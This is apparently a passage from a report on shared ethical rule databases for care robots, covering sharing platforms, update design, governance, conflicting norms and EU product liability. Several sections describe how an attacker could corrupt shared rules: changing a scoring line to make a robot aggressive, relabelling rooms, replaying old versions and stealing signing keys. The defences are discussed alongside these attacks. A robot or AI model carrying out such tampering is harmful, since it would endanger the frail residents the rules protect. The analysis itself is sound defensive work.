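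This is a fair defence of the word "ethical", but it doesn't show that a robot can judge an ambiguous situation. On that point, the article goes no further than quoting a moral philosopher's opinion that the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", the consequences of an action. Winfield and his co-authors accept that the existing ethical robots are laboratory prototypes, far from practical use, and that it is "by no means clear" that people should build ethical machines even if they can.

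Their stronger reply is that almost every robot has some ethical impact, even if nobody intended it to make moral decisions. They therefore want designers to assess and reduce the ethical risks of all such robots. For robots that reason explicitly about ethics, they also propose a probationary period in which people review every ethical decision, including those that caused no harm. This review could reveal behaviours that no rule covers, if the robot records them as decisions.

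Sharkey's approach would be simple to apply to the care-home robot. The robot could leave linen outside bedroom doors, and carers could take the drinks round. It would then be unable to walk in on residents or press them to drink, although the home would get less use from it. But it may still find someone lying on the corridor floor, and its designers have to decide in advance what it should do then.

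## Sharing one rule database among many robots

If the care-home robot finds someone lying on the corridor floor, it needs a rule that people wrote beforehand. With a shared database, the maintainers write and correct that rule once for every robot, instead of each manufacturer doing so separately for its own models. But sharing also means that each robot needs a connection to the database or a recent copy of it, that the database holds far more rules than one robot can check, and that a mistake in it reaches the whole fleet.

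### What robots have shared so far

RoboEarth was an early platform for exchanging what robots had learned. In *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments*, Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues compare it to a Wikipedia for robots. Its central database held "action recipes" (step-by-step descriptions of tasks), models of objects and maps of buildings.

In one experiment, two different robots each had to serve a drink to a patient in bed. The first robot opened a cabinet, worked out how the door moved and uploaded the result. The second robot, in another building, used that result to open a cabinet of the same type. It could not have opened the cabinet without that result because it had no compliant arm, which gives way as it follows an unfamiliar door.

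Before a robot used a recipe, the software checked whether the robot had the parts and abilities the recipe required. It did not check whether the robot should do the task, and the published account describes no norms in the database. The plan for serving the drink was to grasp the bottle, go to the bed, reach out and open the gripper, with no step for asking whether the patient wanted a drink.

Tenorth and colleagues left open how to ensure the quality and safety of shared entries. They wondered whether robots' own experiences could provide ratings, and whether the database would need human moderators. Ratings based on success would not reveal the care-home robot's habit of entering without knocking, because the robot still delivers the linen every time.

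The later RoboBrain project came closer to storing norms. Its network held 44,347 concepts and 98,465 relations drawn from websites and research projects (Saxena, Jain and colleagues, *RoboBrain*, 2014). These included preferences that robots had learned from users about how to move things. For example, a robot should carry eggs slowly and close to the table, and keep a knife away from people.

These preferences were numbers in a formula that scores possible paths. The robot generates some paths and follows the one with the best score. If every path brings the knife close to someone, the robot will still follow the best-scoring one, whereas a prohibition would stop it.

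RoboBrain also gave each entry a probability of being accurate, based on how trusted its source was and whether users approved the entry. This works for facts but not for norms. "Staff enter without knocking" could get a high probability because it accurately describes the care home, but the robot still shouldn't copy the practice.

Engineers often pool recordings from newer fleets to train one model for all the robots. Google DeepMind's AutoRT gathered data for this purpose. Any norms such a model learns are hidden in its weights. AutoRT's handwritten constitution applied to the whole fleet, but the robots did not add to it.

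### A public store of robot rules

The system most like the proposed database comes from OpenMind, a robotics software company. Its documentation describes an exploratory system that stores rules on a test version of Ethereum, a public ledger maintained jointly by many computers. The robot's software downloads the rules and inserts them into the prompts of the language models that choose its actions. The rules are Asimov's three laws, an instruction to act with kindness and respect, and a minimum distance of 50 centimetres from people "unless explicitly instructed otherwise".

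The last rule shows how hard it is to write one list for every robot. A care robot has to come closer than 50 centimetres to hand someone a cup, while a fast warehouse robot should probably stay further away. The rule also doesn't specify who may give the instruction to come closer.

*ERC-7777* (Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sets out the draft standard behind this store. Each rule set has a version number, only authorised users are supposed to change it, and the ledger records who made each change. The standard also includes a compliance check, but in the sample code a robot passes if its record lists the rule as one it has agreed to follow, and the robot's owner can remove rules from that record. A monitor or enforcer would therefore still have to test what the robot does.

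### Three ways to connect a robot to the database

In the first design, the robot describes its situation to a server before each decision and waits for a verdict. The server can always use the latest rules, but the wait may be long. In the RoboEarth experiment, finding the drink recipe and checking the robot's abilities took about 1.41 seconds, and the download took another second or two. SLEEC@run.time averaged only 76 milliseconds, but its workstation was on the robot's local network, where De Sanctis and colleagues measured an average message round trip of 3.4 milliseconds. A server inside the care home could therefore check a robot as it moves, but a slow or distant server suits only decisions that can wait.

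Queries also reveal a lot about residents. To apply the curtain rule, the robot would have to tell the server that someone is undressed. Encryption protects the message in transit, but the server's operator still receives it.

In the second design, the robot keeps a copy of the rules and checks them on board. It can work without a connection, and no information about residents has to leave the building, but its rules may be out of date. In an article for Fortune (2025), OpenMind's chief executive writes that the company's robots download their rules when they boot. If they download them only then, a robot that runs for a month without restarting would be using month-old rules. The sample request in OpenMind's documentation also specifies version 2, so software that copied it unchanged would keep loading version 2 after version 3 came out.

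The third design checks a learned behaviour once, before other robots can download it. Reviewers have time to run simulations and discuss the results, and robots don't have to wait for a check each time they use the behaviour. However, the verdict may not hold everywhere. A hotel robot might learn to enter rooms without knocking after guests have checked out, which is harmless there but would be wrong in a care home where the rooms are occupied. The approval should therefore state the conditions it covers. It should also state which version of the rules the reviewers used, so that maintainers can find and recheck it when a rule changes.

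| Design | Delay during use | If the connection fails | Privacy | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server query for each decision | under 0.1 seconds to several seconds | no verdict | details of each situation leave the robot | none |
| Local copy with updates | usually under 0.1 seconds for a small rule set | the last copy still works | little needs to leave the robot | rules are as old as the last update |
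| Approval before sharing | none | approved behaviours still work | reviewers may receive recordings of residents | approval may predate the current rules |

A care home would do best to use a local copy of the database for everyday checks and also require downloaded skills to be approved in advance. It could reserve server queries for unusual cases when the robot can safely wait.

Maintainers also have to decide what a robot does when it cannot reach the server. This hardly mattered for RoboEarth, because a robot whose query failed was no worse off than before the platform existed. But a robot that cannot reach a rule database is left without rules. OpenMind's loading function returns nothing if its request fails, so another part of the software has to provide a fallback.

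Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a failed confirmation disables the robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps running. Disabling the robot is dangerous if a resident is leaning on it. Disabling only the rules would let an attacker turn them off by blocking the connection. A robot that kept its last confirmed copy of the rules would avoid both problems, and could stop doing riskier tasks as that copy got older.

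### Selecting from ten thousand clauses

A local copy helps only if the robot can check it quickly. If SLEEC@run.time's rule model kept slowing down at the measured rate, from about 300 milliseconds at 300 clauses, 10,000 clauses would take

0.3 seconds × (10,000 / 300)^2.07 ≈ 426 seconds

or about seven minutes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest rule set that De Sanctis and colleagues tested had 1,200 clauses, and different software might scale better. But even a result ten times faster would be useless to a robot outside a bedroom door.

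The robot therefore has to select the relevant rules and load only those. By the same formula, 100 clauses would take about 31 milliseconds. Splitting the database would help even if the robot had to check all of it, because checking time grows faster than the number of clauses. A hundred separate models of 100 clauses each would take about three seconds in total, but the software would then need another step to detect contradictory obligations from different models.

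RoboEarth labels its maps by room, floor, building, street and city, and a robot can search at any of these levels. A rule database could use similar labels to select the law of the country, the policy of the care home and any special rules for one ward. RoboEarth also arranges actions and objects in a hierarchy of types, so a search for a general kind of task also finds more specific versions. With a similar hierarchy, a robot about to enter a bedroom could search upwards to find rules about all private rooms.

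Such a search might take a second or more, so the robot should run it when it starts a task or moves to another part of the building. The greater danger is that the search misses a rule, because the enforcer would then not log violations of it. Rules on consent, injury and calling for help should therefore always stay loaded.

### Changing the rules while robots are working

SLEEC@run.time can replace its rules without changing the enforcer or the rest of the robot's software. After people edit a rule, a compiler translates it into the executable model, and engineers test that model for contradictions and for rules that can never apply. The model uploader then sends the new version to the server that runs the rules.

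De Sanctis and colleagues loaded 110 artificial rule sets this way for their speed tests, each before its own batch of cases. This shows that the upload works, but changing the rules mid-task is harder. Under one of their rules, the robot must gently wake a sleeping patient at mealtime and alert a nurse if the patient is still asleep after five minutes. If a new model arrived after three minutes and started without the old timer, the nurse might never get the alert. The robot should therefore finish or transfer any pending obligations before it changes versions.

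The rule database needs version numbers, and each robot should log which version it used for each decision. Otherwise, investigators could blame a rule that the robot had not yet received. Maintainers should test a new version before any robot uses it, for example by replaying old logs through the new rules and examining every case in which the verdict changed.

Maintainers can then release the update to a small part of the fleet. Suppose a new rule causes a serious error once in every 1,000 days of robot operation. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, it would cause about ten errors a day. A trial on 100 robots for a week covers only 700 robot-days and has about a 50 per cent chance of revealing the error. Extending the trial to 30 days raises the chance to about 95 per cent. If the update corrects a rule that is already causing harm, it may have to go out sooner, with less testing.

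Each robot should keep the previous version of the rule database on board so that it can revert without a connection if the new version turns out to be faulty. Reverting brings back any faults that the update had fixed. It also doesn't remove beliefs that robots formed under the faulty rules, so maintainers would have to identify and recheck those separately.

In RoboBrain, Saxena and colleagues kept incoming information in a separate store, with time stamps, source version numbers and links to the original sources. They built the network of concepts from that store, so engineers could rebuild the network after a failure or after discovering a malicious source. A rule database could likewise keep the original rules and the reasons for them separate from the compiled models that robots download.

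### One mistake or attack reaches every robot

A bad habit that a robot learns from one carer affects one building, but an error in a shared database can affect every robot that installs the update. For example, if a maintainer accidentally deleted the condition "if the person is responsive" from the rule on refused help, the robots might leave unconscious people on the floor because those people had not agreed to a call for help. Buying robots from several manufacturers would not protect a home if they all used the same database.

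An attacker could cause similar harm without changing a rule. If the database also holds maps or definitions, relabelling bedrooms as storerooms would stop the privacy rules from applying there. Attackers could also submit false demonstrations or vote for a harmful entry on a platform that accepts public ratings.

Vanderelst and Winfield showed how much can depend on a small part of a robot's ethical software. As in their other experiments, one NAO robot stood in for a human. It had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and its ethical layer could make it do nothing, go to either button or point to either button.

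With its original program, the robot helped the stand-in by waving its arms to point out the right button when the stand-in headed for the wrong one. The researchers then changed a single line in the part of the program that scores outcomes. One change made the robot competitive, so it went to the correct button itself and sometimes blocked the stand-in's way. Another made it aggressive. Because the robot could predict what would help the stand-in, it could also predict what would harm it, and it directed the stand-in away from the correct button.

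Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising". They already had full access to the program, so the experiment did not test how easily an outsider could gain access. It does show that an intruder who reached the scoring rules would not have to build a harmful robot from scratch. They imagine an attacker changing the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They argue that explicit ethics makes robots especially vulnerable because it concentrates control of their behaviour in a few rules. In their view, this risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, even with strong governance.

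Their conclusion applies most strongly to software that, like theirs, chooses the robot's actions. If an enforcer can only block actions, corrupting its rules can remove protection or make the robot useless, but can't make it do something new. SLEEC@run.time can start actions, so a corrupted rule could do more damage. The maintainers could reduce the risk by letting the shared database start only a short list of actions, such as calling a nurse or moving aside.

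### Protecting the shared rules

Vanderelst and Winfield think the best protection against misused settings is to build the ethical rules into the robot, where neither users nor support engineers can change them. This conflicts with the main purpose of a shared database, which is to correct rules after delivery. Building the rules in also wouldn't stop a dishonest manufacturer, a risk for which they see no technical solution. An updatable database needs defences that make unauthorised changes difficult and limit the effects of those that get through.

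Signed updates are the first of these defences. The maintainers use a secret key to attach a digital signature to each version, and the robot checks it with a matching public key. If anyone alters the rules before they reach the robot, the check fails. The robot should also refuse an old version, even one with a valid signature, unless the maintainers have issued a new signed order to go back to it. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall rules with a known fault.

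A signature shows who released a rule but doesn't show that the rule is right. Vanderelst and Winfield warn that determined attackers may steal the signing keys. Requiring signatures from two people with separate keys, as Arkin did for changes to his governor's permanent rules, would make theft harder and give a second person a chance to notice mistakes.

Provenance records help after something has gone wrong. If each rule's author, reason and earlier wording are recorded, maintainers can find and remove everything that came from a compromised account. A public ledger makes secret changes harder, because anyone can compare versions. The draft standard lets an authorised user replace the current rule set, although OpenMind's chief executive calls the company's guardrails "immutable" in Fortune. The ledger preserves the rules' history, but people still have to read it to notice a bad change.

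The last defence is a small set of local rules that the server cannot remove. The care-home robot could always stop when it touches someone unexpectedly, never press a drink on a person who has refused it, and call a carer if it finds someone on the floor. These rules would still work if the central database were corrupted. The sample code from Liphardt and colleagues would not protect such rules from the robot's owner, who can remove any rule from the robot's record.

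Local rules can also conflict with a good update. Suppose a home permanently forbids the robot to enter a bedroom after the resident has told it to stay out. The central database then adds an obligation to look for people in every room during a fire. If the robot gives the local rule priority, it will not enter the bedroom of a resident who sent it away that morning. Maintainers should therefore test each update together with the local rules of the homes that will receive it. A household that keeps its local rules private would have to run the test itself before installing the update.

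## Who writes the rules and settles conflicts between them

Testing an update against a home's local rules can reveal a conflict, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority. They need some justification for deciding on behalf of others, and enough money to keep the rules up to date.

### Five candidates

Manufacturers have gone furthest in putting rules into practice. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote AutoRT's constitution, and OpenMind put its rules on a public ledger. A manufacturer knows what its robots can sense and can correct a faulty rule quickly. But its authority comes only from having built the robot, and a rule that makes the robot slower or more hesitant may reduce sales. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, advise scepticism about an organisation's ethical claims unless it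 publishes evidence, such as the membership and terms of reference of its ethics board.

Standards bodies get their authority from expertise and from consensus in their committees. In 2016, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, which Winfield and Jirotka call perhaps the world's first ethical standard for robotics. It describes hazards such as deception, addiction and loss of privacy, and advises designers on how to assess and reduce them. ISO, the international standards organisation, has a safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482. Companies can ignore most standards, but a regulator can require compliance for a licence, and a government can require it in a contract. For example, a health service could spread an approved rule database without a new law by buying only robots that use it.

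States can make rules compulsory, and an elected government can claim to act for everyone in its territory. States also issue non-binding guidance. For example, the EPSRC, Britain's engineering research council, put five principles of robotics online in 2011. One of them, listed in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), is that people should be able to tell who is legally responsible for a robot. BSI later incorporated the five principles into BS 8611. However, a state's authority ends at its border, and manufacturers sell the same robot in many countries.

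International bodies can claim to represent more people than any state can. UNESCO's commission COMEST issued its report on robotics ethics on that basis, but COMEST can only advise.

The people who live and work with a robot have the most direct claim to write its rules, because its behaviour affects them every day. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, has polled the public about robot conduct and programmed a robot with the answers. But in a care home, residents, relatives and staff may want different things, and whoever runs the poll decides whom to ask.

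### New standards for humanoid and social robots

Standards bodies have turned to humanoid and social robots in the past two years. In September 2025, a group at IEEE published *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards*, which covers the classification of humanoids, their stability and their interaction with people. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, describes it as a roadmap for future standards, not a standard itself. The study recommends making all robot behaviours transparent and interruptible, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. That would be a useful rule for a care home, with an exception for a robot supporting someone's weight.

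In June 2026, IEEE approved a project to draft a recommended practice for robots that have sustained social interaction with people (IEEE, 2026). Its scope includes the displacement of human relationships and "normative shaping", which presumably means a robot's influence on people's norms. It excludes factory, military and police robots but seems to include care robots.

ISO began developing a safety standard for humanoid robots in July 2025, and the work should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company taking part in it. Committees debate a draft, and then ISO's wider membership comments and votes. This process gives many experts a chance to find mistakes, but it is too slow to correct a rule that is already causing harm.

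A committee under China's industry ministry developed a national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, and the first edition was released in 2026. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists six areas, one of which is safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industry users took part, but people who would live with the robots are not mentioned among the participants. The safety and ethics standards apply to the whole industrial lifecycle, according to the Henan government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026).

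For now, standards are more useful as sources for a rule database than as substitutes for one. A robot cannot load a roadmap or an unfinished draft as a set of rules. People would have to translate the hazards in BS 8611 into conditions and obligations, as writers of SLEEC rules do with principles. China's framework would probably need similar work. The ontology standard IEEE 7007 is closer to a form that software can use, but it contains no rules.

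### The cost of upkeep

Even a list of documents is expensive to maintain. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch collected 167 sets of guidelines on automated decisions in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, without dedicated funding. It last updated the inventory in April 2020. AlgorithmWatch tried unsuccessfully to get volunteers to maintain it, and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. The inventory remains online as an archive.

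Some errors remain in the inventory, which dates COMEST's report on robotics ethics to 2010, seven years too early, and lists the same French strategy under two names. Such mistakes do little harm in an archive, but in a rule database a wrong date could make a robot follow a superseded rule, and a duplicate could remain unchanged after maintainers had corrected the other copy.

Maintaining a rule database would take much more work than collecting the rules, because its maintainers must also test them and handle complaints. If the database held 10,000 clauses, reviewing each one for half an hour a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs, not counting the time to write new rules. Manufacturers could pay for this through a fee on each robot, but the maintainers would then depend on the companies whose robots they restrict.

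EthicsNet, a project from about 2018, aimed to collect examples for teaching ethical behaviour to AI, much as ImageNet had supplied labelled pictures for image recognition. The project invited ideas on how to do this. One plan was to gather norms from people as they used an AI assistant for ordinary tasks and told it when they would have preferred it to act differently. They would therefore provide examples without having to label data as a separate task.

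The EthicsNet plan depended on partnerships with companies that made popular assistants, and on users from many cultures, who would teach conflicting norms. It left open how to resolve those conflicts. EthicsNet does not seem to have become a source of rules for robots, since SLEEC@run.time, AutoRT and RoboGuard all use rules written by their own developers. The method would also have repeated the original problem in the care home, because the staff who don't knock would have taught the robot.

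*SCRUPLES* contains 625,000 moral judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, about 20 for each. It keeps the distribution of judgements, so readers can see where people disagreed. But the judgements come from members of one community and concern human conduct, and someone would still have to derive rules for robots from them and revise those rules as opinions changed.

### How people disagree about robot conduct

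Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot survey in which the Open Roboethics initiative asked eight people how a mail-delivery robot should act when it needs a lift. The twelve scenarios varied whether the mail was urgent, whether a person was waiting or already inside, and whether that person was carrying nothing, carrying heavy items or using a wheelchair. The respondents ranked four actions for the robot: yield, do nothing, ask the person to get out, and explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

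For urgent mail, the combined rankings favoured talking to the person in every scenario, and doing nothing came last. For other mail, they favoured yielding, and refusing to yield came last. The researchers trained a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, to follow these rankings. Eight people are too few to represent the public, and combining their rankings hid how much they disagreed, so the robot would respond to someone in a wheelchair the same way whether all eight respondents had agreed or only five.

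In a larger poll by the same group, 325 people considered a conflict like the one over the resident's drink. The patient, Emma, is a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself, and her doctor has told her to stop drinking. According to Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), more than three quarters thought the robot should obey a patient's requests at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, however, people were evenly split. Maintainers could therefore write quite different rules depending on which of these questions they asked.

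The 2021 RO-MAN conference held a competition to design an ethical home robot. Teams programmed a simulated robot to fetch things for a mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog (*Roboethics as a Design Challenge*). Seven teams tried, but only one completed a submission, according to Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021). That team's robot had to prevent harm, respect privacy and act as an extension of the mother. For example, it would not deliver alcohol when she was out, or chocolate to the baby when the dog was in the room.

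Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports a poll of 172 people in North America about a solution that assumes the mother always means well and chooses well. About 60 per cent disliked this assumption. About 43 per cent found the solution effective, and around 40 per cent were undecided. One judge asked what would happen if the mother were drunk, and another asked whether the robot should give the daughter her mother's gun if an armed thief broke in. A respondent asked what the robot should do if two parents disagreed.

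The team had put preventing harm first, but more respondents seemed to value privacy over physical safety. The organisers suggested that people may not have believed a home robot could hurt them. Robots that plan with vision-language models may favour safety over privacy. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten such models on 8,707 artificial household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that favoured different values. In one scene, a robot could clean up spilled water or comfort a crying woman. The models tended to choose actions that favoured safety or fitted in with people's routines, and less often chose those that favoured privacy.

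### Three conflicts in the care home

These disagreements produce different kinds of conflict in a rule database, and a procedure that settles one may fail on another. The care home could face all three of these:

- **Between rules.** A resident asks the robot to take a glass of sherry to her neighbour, whose medicine does not mix with alcohol. One rule tells the robot to explain its refusals, and another tells it to keep health details private.
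- **Between communities.** In this home, residents want the robot to knock at all hours. In another home, they have asked it to come in quietly at night because knocking wakes them.
- **Between the central rules and a user's wishes.** A central rule tells the robot to make sure residents drink enough, but the resident refuses her cup.

#### Fixed priority

The simplest procedure is to rank the rules in advance, as Asimov did. This works in the sherry example. If privacy ranks above explanation, the robot declines without giving the medical reason and suggests that the resident speak to a nurse.

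A single ranking cannot satisfy both homes about knocking at night, and it also handles the refused drink badly. If health ranks above autonomy, the robot keeps pressing her to drink. If autonomy ranks higher, the robot accepts every refusal, even when dehydration has left her confused. It would be better to accept the refusal and tell a nurse, but a ranking can select that response only if someone has already written it into the rules.

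#### Local exceptions

A local exception settles the disagreement between the homes by letting each keep its own practice. But the staff who enter without knocking during the day could use the same procedure to make their habit official. The central database should therefore specify which rules a home may change and whose agreement it needs. Changing the rule on entering a bedroom should require the agreement of the resident who sleeps there.

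The home also needs a reliable way to apply the exception. When Han and colleagues told models to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preferences, the models chose wrongly 80 per cent of the time on average. Random choice would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time if only one of the roughly seven actions in each scene were correct. A home that wants its robot to put privacy first should use an enforcer, because a sentence in the model's instructions may have little effect.

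#### Voting

Suppose 30 residents vote on how the robot should deliver linen at night, and rank the options as follows.

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | knock | leave linen outside | enter quietly |
| 10 | leave linen outside | enter quietly | knock |
| 8 | enter quietly | knock | leave linen outside |

If the home counts only first choices, knocking wins, even though 18 of the 30 would rather have the robot enter quietly than knock. Comparing the options in pairs produces no overall winner, because majorities prefer knocking to leaving the linen outside, leaving it outside to quiet entry, and quiet entry to knocking. This is Condorcet's paradox, and the result can depend on the voting method.

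The residents do not need a common answer here, since each has a separate door. A vote makes more sense for something they share, such as the robot's schedule for cleaning the lounge. It would be a poor way to settle the refused drink, because other residents have no right to decide whether one woman should be pressed to take it. They also should not vote on whether to reveal the neighbour's medicine.

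#### Appeal to a person or board

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that negotiates with the user before anyone else has to decide. In its example, Mohammed, a care-home resident with breathing problems and depression, wants to relax and asks for a bag that may contain cigarettes, but the home forbids smoking. The robot works out what he wants and how he expects to get it, then checks whether this conflicts with standing objectives such as health. If so, it refuses, explains why and offers alternatives such as chewing gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

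The robot infers from the user's insistence on the bag that he wants to smoke. Paster and colleagues admit that he may just want his phone, that the scheme assumes he shares the robot's concern for his health, and that it gives no explicit guidance for conflicts between users. Asking him what he wants from the bag would be better than inferring it from his insistence.

Negotiation works well in the case of the refused drink. The robot can offer something else once, accept a second refusal and tell the nurse, who can find out what is wrong. In the sherry case, the nurse could ask the neighbour whether he minds others knowing about his medicine. Recurring questions, such as whether homes may permit quiet entry at night, should go to a board whose decision becomes a rule. The board may take weeks, so the robot needs a safe default in the meantime.

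Experts on a board will not always agree either. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), two ethicists rated how robots reminded people to take medicine. Most ratings were between 3 and 5 out of 5, but one ethicist found it unacceptable for a robot to ask repeatedly. A board should therefore publish its reasons, including those of members who disagreed, so a later board can reconsider the decision.

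### A shared minimum with local additions

One way to combine these procedures is to keep a short central list of rules that no home can weaken. Each home could then add stricter rules, as well as its own rules on matters the list doesn't cover. The central list might forbid robots from hitting people, entering bedrooms without the resident's permission or ignoring refusals, and require them to call for help in an emergency.

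There is some basis for agreement on such a list. Winfield and Jirotka found ten sets of principles for robots and AI published by the end of 2017, seven of them that year. They had much in common, including avoiding harm, respecting dignity and privacy, and keeping humans responsible. People also agree on some specific cases. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot helping an older adult sort pills. Ordinary opinion and most of the ethical theories the experts applied favoured caution about deception when the person was struggling with the task.

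The main objection is that central rules would impose one culture's values on everyone. Most published principles come from rich countries, and AlgorithmWatch's list includes one set of guidelines from Africa and none from Latin America. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms and found that everyday norms differ between cultures and have changed over time. The change over time is a reason to revise even the central list.

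One reply is that a robot without central rules would still follow somebody's values, perhaps those of its manufacturer, the people who trained its language model or the staff it watches. A published list at least lets people find the values and challenge them. Another reply is that local additions to the list can accommodate many differences, such as how to greet people, when to be quiet and whether to serve alcohol.

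Local control can also suppress disagreement within a community. In the competition household, rules that treated the robot as an extension of the mother gave the daughter little say. In the care home, staff could write local rules that residents dislike but are too dependent to oppose, and a minimum set of central rules protects those residents.

These replies only partly answer the objection. In some families, adult children customarily make decisions for their parents, and a central rule upholding a resident's own refusal would override that custom. The rule could let a resident ask her daughter to decide for her, and let the resident withdraw that permission later. This still puts the individual before the family, a moral choice the maintainers should state openly. It seems the right choice for a robot that could press a drink on someone, but those who disagree should be able to challenge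 it.

No single organisation is well placed to maintain both the central minimum and each home's additions. A public body, with residents and care workers on its committee, could decide the minimum, and a standards body could turn it into precise, tested rules. Manufacturers could then connect those rules to each robot's sensors, and each home could maintain its own additions. Dividing the work this way would slow urgent corrections, so the public body would need the power to issue a temporary rule and review it afterwards.

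### Registries, review boards and ombudspersons

People can challenge a rule only if they know which robot broke it or applied it badly, and who is responsible for that robot. Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) sets out proposals by Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry association. Robots would carry licence plates linked to a database of owners and operators. Independent ethical review boards would work as they do in biotechnology, and robot ombudspeople would liaise between the public and policymakers. The association also proposed standard tests, published information about algorithms, and awards for good design, though awards, while quick to set up, don't help anyone with a complaint.

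Winfield and Jirotka propose a different kind of ombudsperson, who would let a company's employees raise ethical concerns in confidence. Both kinds would be useful for a rule database, because an engineer might know that a rule on consent fails with deaf residents, while a visitor might see a robot press someone to drink. Winfield and Jirotka also expect robots that reason explicitly about ethics to need more human oversight than other robots, because a wrong ethical choice can have serious consequences. A runtime checker would therefore add work for a review board.

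A daughter visiting the care home who saw the robot insist that a resident drink could read its plate and look up the operator in the registry. The registry would also have to record which rule database the robot uses, because the home might have followed a faulty central rule. The operator could use the robot's log to supply the version of the rules in force that day. An ombudsperson could then refer the case to the home if the fault lay in a local exception, or to the central board if other homes had the same rule.

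## Who is liable when a checked robot does harm

Suppose the case that reaches the ombudsperson is an injury. The care-home robot opens the door of room 14 without knocking, and the door hits the resident standing behind it. She falls and breaks her hip. The robot had a runtime check and used a shared rule database, so one of four things may have gone wrong:

- The robot learned badly. It copied the staff's habit of not knocking. The database had a rule on knocking, but the check read only written plans, which did not mention how to enter.
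- The database lacked a rule. The check examined the door opening itself, but no rule required a knock.
- The check misread the scene. The rule existed, but the robot's map listed room 14 as a linen store.
- The operator refused an update. The maintainers had added the rule a month earlier, and the home's manager declined to install it.

The resident could make two kinds of claim. In a fault claim, usually against the home, she has to show that someone was careless. In a product liability claim against the companies behind the robot, she has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

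### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Robots already on the market by then remain under the 1985 law.

The resident must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. People can therefore expect a robot for frail residents to be safer at doors than one for a warehouse.

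Product liability covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It covers a broken hip, but not an invasion of privacy or discrimination by itself. If the resident had been in bed and only embarrassed, she would have to rely on other laws. Many rules in an ethical database guard against harms of this second kind, and product liability gives companies little reason to maintain those rules.

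### Whether a rule database is a product

Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, but information does not. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, give e-books and bare source code as examples of information. A rule database has features of both software and information, because anyone can read a rule such as "knock before entering an occupied bedroom", and the same rule controls a machine once someone compiles it into an enforcer.

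The database could also be a component, which is any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it. Components include related services, which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A rule database is similar because it also supplies current information that a machine acts on.

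Its status probably depends on how the rules reach the robot.

| Form of the database | Likely status | Who answers for a defect in it |
|---|---|---|
| Published list that the robot maker's engineers turn into code | information | the robot maker, for its own code |
| Compiled rules that the robot downloads | software component | robot maker and database operator |
| Server that returns verdicts | software or related service | robot maker and database operator |
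| Plain-language rules that the robot feeds to a language model | unclear | at least the robot maker, if the robot is unsafe as a result |

The last form, a constitution, is the hardest to classify. It is a text file, which suggests it is information rather than a product, but its only purpose is to control the robot. The directive treats some files as products, namely those that direct machines such as 3D printers to make a physical object. A robot's constitution makes no object, so a court would have to extend this category for the constitution to count as a product. No court can have settled this yet, because the directive does not cover any product until December.

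The second and third rows assume that the robot maker supplied the database or agreed to its use. Recommending a database, or leaving an interface open for one, does not count as agreement. If the home chose its own database through such an interface, the resident could claim from the operator only if the database were a product. If it were a service, the directive might give her no claim for its faults, although the robot could still be defective.

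European Union product liability law excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include ethical rules written by volunteers. A robot maker that built those rules into its product would be the only party liable for their defects. If a database rule caused the harm, the maker could escape liability by proving that obeying the law made the robot defective, but only if a government had made the database compulsory.

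### Liability for each cause

If the robot learned badly, its manufacturer is the main defendant. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. Article 11 removes this defence for defects in software under the manufacturer's control, and the recitals include machine-learning algorithms. If the staff set the robot a bad example, the manufacturer still owes the resident the same compensation, because a third party's contribution does not reduce its liability.

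The maker could argue in its defence that nobody, even with the most advanced knowledge available, could have discovered the defect. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof that no perfect checker exists does not support this argument, because it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible robot. Anyone could find door openings with no knock before them in this robot's log. The directive also allows member states to withdraw this defence for certain kinds of product.

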